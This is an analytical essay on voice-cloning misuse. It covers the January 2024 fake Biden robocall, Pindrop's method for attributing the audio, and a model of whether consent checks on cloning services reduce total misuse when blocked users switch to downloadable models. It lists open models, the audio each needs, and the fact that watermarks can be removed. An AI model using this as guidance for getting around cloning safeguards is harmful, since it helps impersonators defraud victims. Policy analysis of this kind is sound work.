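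Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America gave the Senate's committee on aging figures that don't clearly support his claim that scam losses had "exploded" since generative AI became commercially available. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Ben Winters* (2026), losses reported to the FBI grew by 97% from 2019 to 2021, 81% from 2021 to 2023, and 67% from 2023 to 2025. Each increase was larger in dollars than the last, but percentage growth was fastest before generative AI tools were on sale.

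The totals also include scams that no consent check could prevent, because they don't need a particular person's voice. In a letter to ElevenLabs published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan points out that the company offers "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", which a romance scammer could use without cloning anyone.

### The Biden robocall

The fake Biden call of January 2024 is the best-documented case of harm from a cloned voice, largely because the FCC obtained the related emails. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the call over one weekend.

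On the morning of Saturday 20 January, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew about AI, a New Orleans magician named Paul Carpenter. Just over an hour later, Carpenter sent back two versions in Biden's voice, made on ElevenLabs' website. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. In an NBC News story reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Carpenter said the audio had taken less than 20 minutes to make and cost $1, and that he hadn't known how Kramer would distribute it. By Sunday evening, a robocall company had placed 9,581 calls to New Hampshire voters. The caller ID falsely showed a number belonging to a former state party chair's household.

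ElevenLabs had not yet introduced its blocklist, and its cloning feature required a credit card but no proof that Biden had agreed.

In *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, Pindrop's chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024), explains how the company linked the Biden robocall to ElevenLabs. Its software split the 39 seconds of audio into quarter-second segments and computed a "fakeprint", an embedding that preserves traces of speech synthesis instead of the speaker's identity. Pindrop compared this with the fakeprints of 122 speech systems and found a 99% likelihood that the audio came from "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components".

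The second half of that phrase matters because two companies can build their products on the same vocoder. Carpenter removed the doubt a month later by showing NBC how he had made the recording. The FCC cites both Pindrop's analysis and NBC's story as its evidence of which tool he used.

ElevenLabs traced the clip to a user's account and suspended the account, but the FCC describes reaching Kramer by tracing the calls through the telephone network. An industry group that traces robocalls found that Lingo Telecom had put some of the calls on the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which in turn named its sister company, Voice Broadcasting. Voice Broadcasting had been working for Kramer. When Murphy and colleagues reported the suspension, it wasn't clear whether ElevenLabs had given the user's payment details to the authorities. So even the best example of a vendor tracing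 misuse doesn't clearly show that the vendor's records led to the person responsible.

Kramer has faced three legal actions with very different results:

- The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024. The offence was the false caller ID, so the fine would have been possible without any cloning.
- A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025 of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. According to Ramer, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. The defence argued that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the primary and that the message never gave his name.
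- A federal court ordered him in November 2025 to pay $22,500 to three voters. He had failed to appear in the case, which the League of Women Voters and the voters brought.

Kramer has refused to pay the fine or the court award, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The telephone companies were easier to hold to account. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, and the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* records a May 2025 settlement with Voice Broadcasting and Life. None of these actions was against ElevenLabs.

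### How often does anyone identify the tool?

The cloning service has been identified in very few incidents since then. Later in 2024, somebody used ElevenLabs' software to imitate Elon Musk in a fake YouTube live stream about elections and cryptocurrency. The security company Recorded Future also concluded that year that a Russian influence campaign had very likely used ElevenLabs to narrate its videos, though the narration may have used a stock voice rather than a clone.

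Fraud cases usually lack even this much detail. Hassan's letter to ElevenLabs describes several, including a New York man who went to prison for taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Victims said they had heard a relative's cloned voice. The letter doesn't name the software used in any of these frauds.

It is sometimes unclear whether a caller used a cloned voice. Ferraro's earliest example is a Pennsylvania lawyer who nearly sent $9,000 in bail money in February 2020 after a call from what sounded like his son. ElevenLabs launched its product about three years later. The caller may have used another cloning tool, or may have been a young man crying in his own voice on a bad line.

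Police and prosecutors have little reason to investigate the cloning software, because they have to prove who took the money. In October 2026, Mexican authorities arrested a former state treasurer, several relatives and a bodyguard over an extortion scheme involving cloned voices of officials (Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices*, 2026). The same month, US police accused scammers of cloning a sheriff's voice (Cole, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, 2026). Prosecutors could convict the people behind such schemes without knowing which model produced the voices.

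The technical methods are also new. Klein (2024), a research engineer at Pindrop, said the company had only recently started to investigate how to identify the system behind a fake. Pindrop later compared recordings with more than 350 systems, up from the 122 it used on the Biden call, but it can't name a system that isn't in its collection.

Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher, told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs' classifier was among the first he tried on a suspicious clip because so many people used the company's software. Investigators who check the best-known product first will find it more often than an obscure one, which probably makes ElevenLabs look worse than its competitors. When an impostor runs a model at home, there is no account to suspend and no company to answer a journalist's questions, so investigators are least likely to name the tool in those cases.

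No public data show what share of harmful clones come from services with strict checks, services with tick boxes, or downloaded models. Winters argues that openly advertised products matter, along with open-source and criminal tools. That is plausible, since the Consumer Federation's own testers found Speechify easy to misuse, but their test doesn't show how many scammers have misused it.

### The substitution argument

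The main objection to consent checks is that blocked users can move to a laxer service or an open-weight model. In the 2024 audits, testers used one cloning tool to defeat another's check, so a lax service can also weaken a stricter one's check.

Suppose a check blocks a share $b$ of the people who would otherwise have misused the service, and a share $s$ of those blocked people succeed somewhere else. Total misuse then falls by

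$$b\,(1-s)$$

Suppose a consent check stops 80% of impostors, and three quarters of those it stops succeed with another tool. Out of 100 impostors, 20 get past the check, 60 make their clones elsewhere, and 20 give up. The vendor can truthfully report that misuse of its own product has fallen by 80%, but total misuse has fallen by only 20% ($0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$).

| Blocked users who succeed elsewhere | Fall in misuse if the check blocks 80% | Fall in misuse if it blocks 95% |
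|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 95% |
| Half | 40% | 48% |
| Three quarters | 20% | 24% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

If three quarters of blocked users succeed elsewhere, a vendor that improves its check from blocking 80% of misuse attempts to blocking 95% prevents only about four percentage points more misuse overall. Reducing the share who succeed elsewhere to half, with the check still at 80%, would prevent 20 points more. Once a few companies have decent checks, improving the weakest services therefore matters more than further improving the strictest ones. This is a good argument for common standards if most blocked users go to other hosted services, but such standards won't help much if they go to downloaded models.

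The values of $s$ in the table are illustrative because nobody has published an estimate. Vendors could at least count how many blocked users later verify successfully or abandon their accounts, but they couldn't see what those users did on another company's service.

### What can people download?

Several capable cloning models are free to download, and they need very little audio.

| Model | Released | Sample needed | What its makers attached |
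|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS-v2, from Coqui | 2023 | About 6 seconds | Non-commercial licence |
| F5-TTS, from academic researchers | 2024 | Under 15 seconds | Non-commercial licence for the weights |
| Chatterbox, from Resemble AI | 2025 | About 10 seconds | Permissive licence, PerTh watermark |
| Qwen3-TTS, from Alibaba | January 2026 | About 3 seconds | Permissive licence |

Users can clone a voice with any of these models without being asked for the speaker's consent. A non-commercial licence does little to deter fraudsters. Chatterbox adds Resemble AI's watermark by default, but users can remove that code. Pindrop points out that many open-source systems have no watermark and that developers outside the US made several of them, which makes enforcement difficult.

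Withholding a model can delay its spread. Meta announced its Voicebox speech generator in 2023 and kept it private because of the risk of misuse. Other developers then published models that could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, so keeping Voicebox private didn't keep the capability from the public for long.

In August 2025, Microsoft researchers released VibeVoice, a model that could imitate a speaker from a short sample and generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four voices. Microsoft's terms prohibited impersonating anyone without explicit, recorded consent. The software also added a hidden watermark and an audible notice that AI had made the audio. In early September, Microsoft tried to withdraw the model by disabling its code repository, explaining that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent".

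The withdrawal came too late to remove the model. Microsoft had published VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the software. Volunteers soon put the code and weights back online, in copies that Microsoft could not switch off.

Microsoft took a more promising approach that December with a smaller, real-time version of VibeVoice. The release included ready-made voices but not the component needed to create new ones from a recording, and Microsoft asked developers who wanted a custom voice to contact the company. This limits what the release can do, so it doesn't depend on users obeying the terms. Skilled developers might rebuild the missing component, but a casual user would find it much easier to choose another model.

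Scammers no longer need a commercial service to hold a live conversation in a cloned voice, either. Hassan's letter cites a September 2025 study by the security company NCC Group, which found real-time cloning tools "accessible to those with even limited technical and financial means". Organised scam operations with the resources to run a call centre could presumably find someone to install a speech model.

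### Who gives up, and who moves on?

Many users refused by one service probably don't look for another tool, so the substitution argument doesn't apply to them. The people who used ElevenLabs in early 2023 to make celebrities say vile things mostly wanted a joke or a reaction, and some would have lost interest if the site had asked for a live reading. Downloading a model, getting it to run and finding suitable settings takes more effort than uploading a clip, although websites that host open-weight models have made using them fairly easy.

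The Biden case gives some support to both sides. Carpenter made the recording for $150, in under 20 minutes, with a tool that had almost no checks. A strict check would at least have made the work less attractive. But Kramer was determined and had chosen Carpenter because he seemed skilled and fast. Kramer also received the recording more than a day before the calls went out, so Carpenter would have had time to find another tool.

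Counting offenders can also exaggerate the benefit. Suppose 60 out of 100 impostors are casual users, a quarter of whom persist after a refusal, and the other 40 are professionals who always find another tool. A check that blocks 80% of both groups reduces the number of harmful clones by 36%. But if the professionals cause 90% of the financial harm, losses fall by only 6%. A consent check might therefore prevent a good deal of bullying, harassment and pranks while doing little about organised fraud. Loss statistics would leave out much of that benefit, since a fake recording can ruin a teacher's reputation without causing any financial loss.

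The checks could also reduce harm by pushing impostors to tools that make less convincing clones, which would do less damage on average. With the earlier figures, if clones made elsewhere caused 80% as much harm, total harm would fall by 32% instead of 20%. The quality gap is probably shrinking. Resemble AI reports that listeners preferred its free Chatterbox model to ElevenLabs in side-by-side comparisons, though the company has an interest in that result.

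Defenders of hosted services also point out that these services keep records, whereas someone running a model on their own computer needn't keep any. A strict check can therefore reduce misuse but also leave investigators with fewer records. If all 100 impostors in the original example first used a service with a tick box, there would be 100 accounts for investigators to find. If 60 of them switched to downloaded models after the service added its check, misuse would fall from 100 cases to 80, but the number linked to an account would fall from 100 to 20.

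Those lost records matter less if nobody would have used them. Governments rarely ask ElevenLabs for information, so at present most of the accounts would probably have gone unexamined. A check that prevents 20 clones therefore seems more useful than the records it loses. That could change if police routinely identified the cloning tool and asked the vendor for the user's details.
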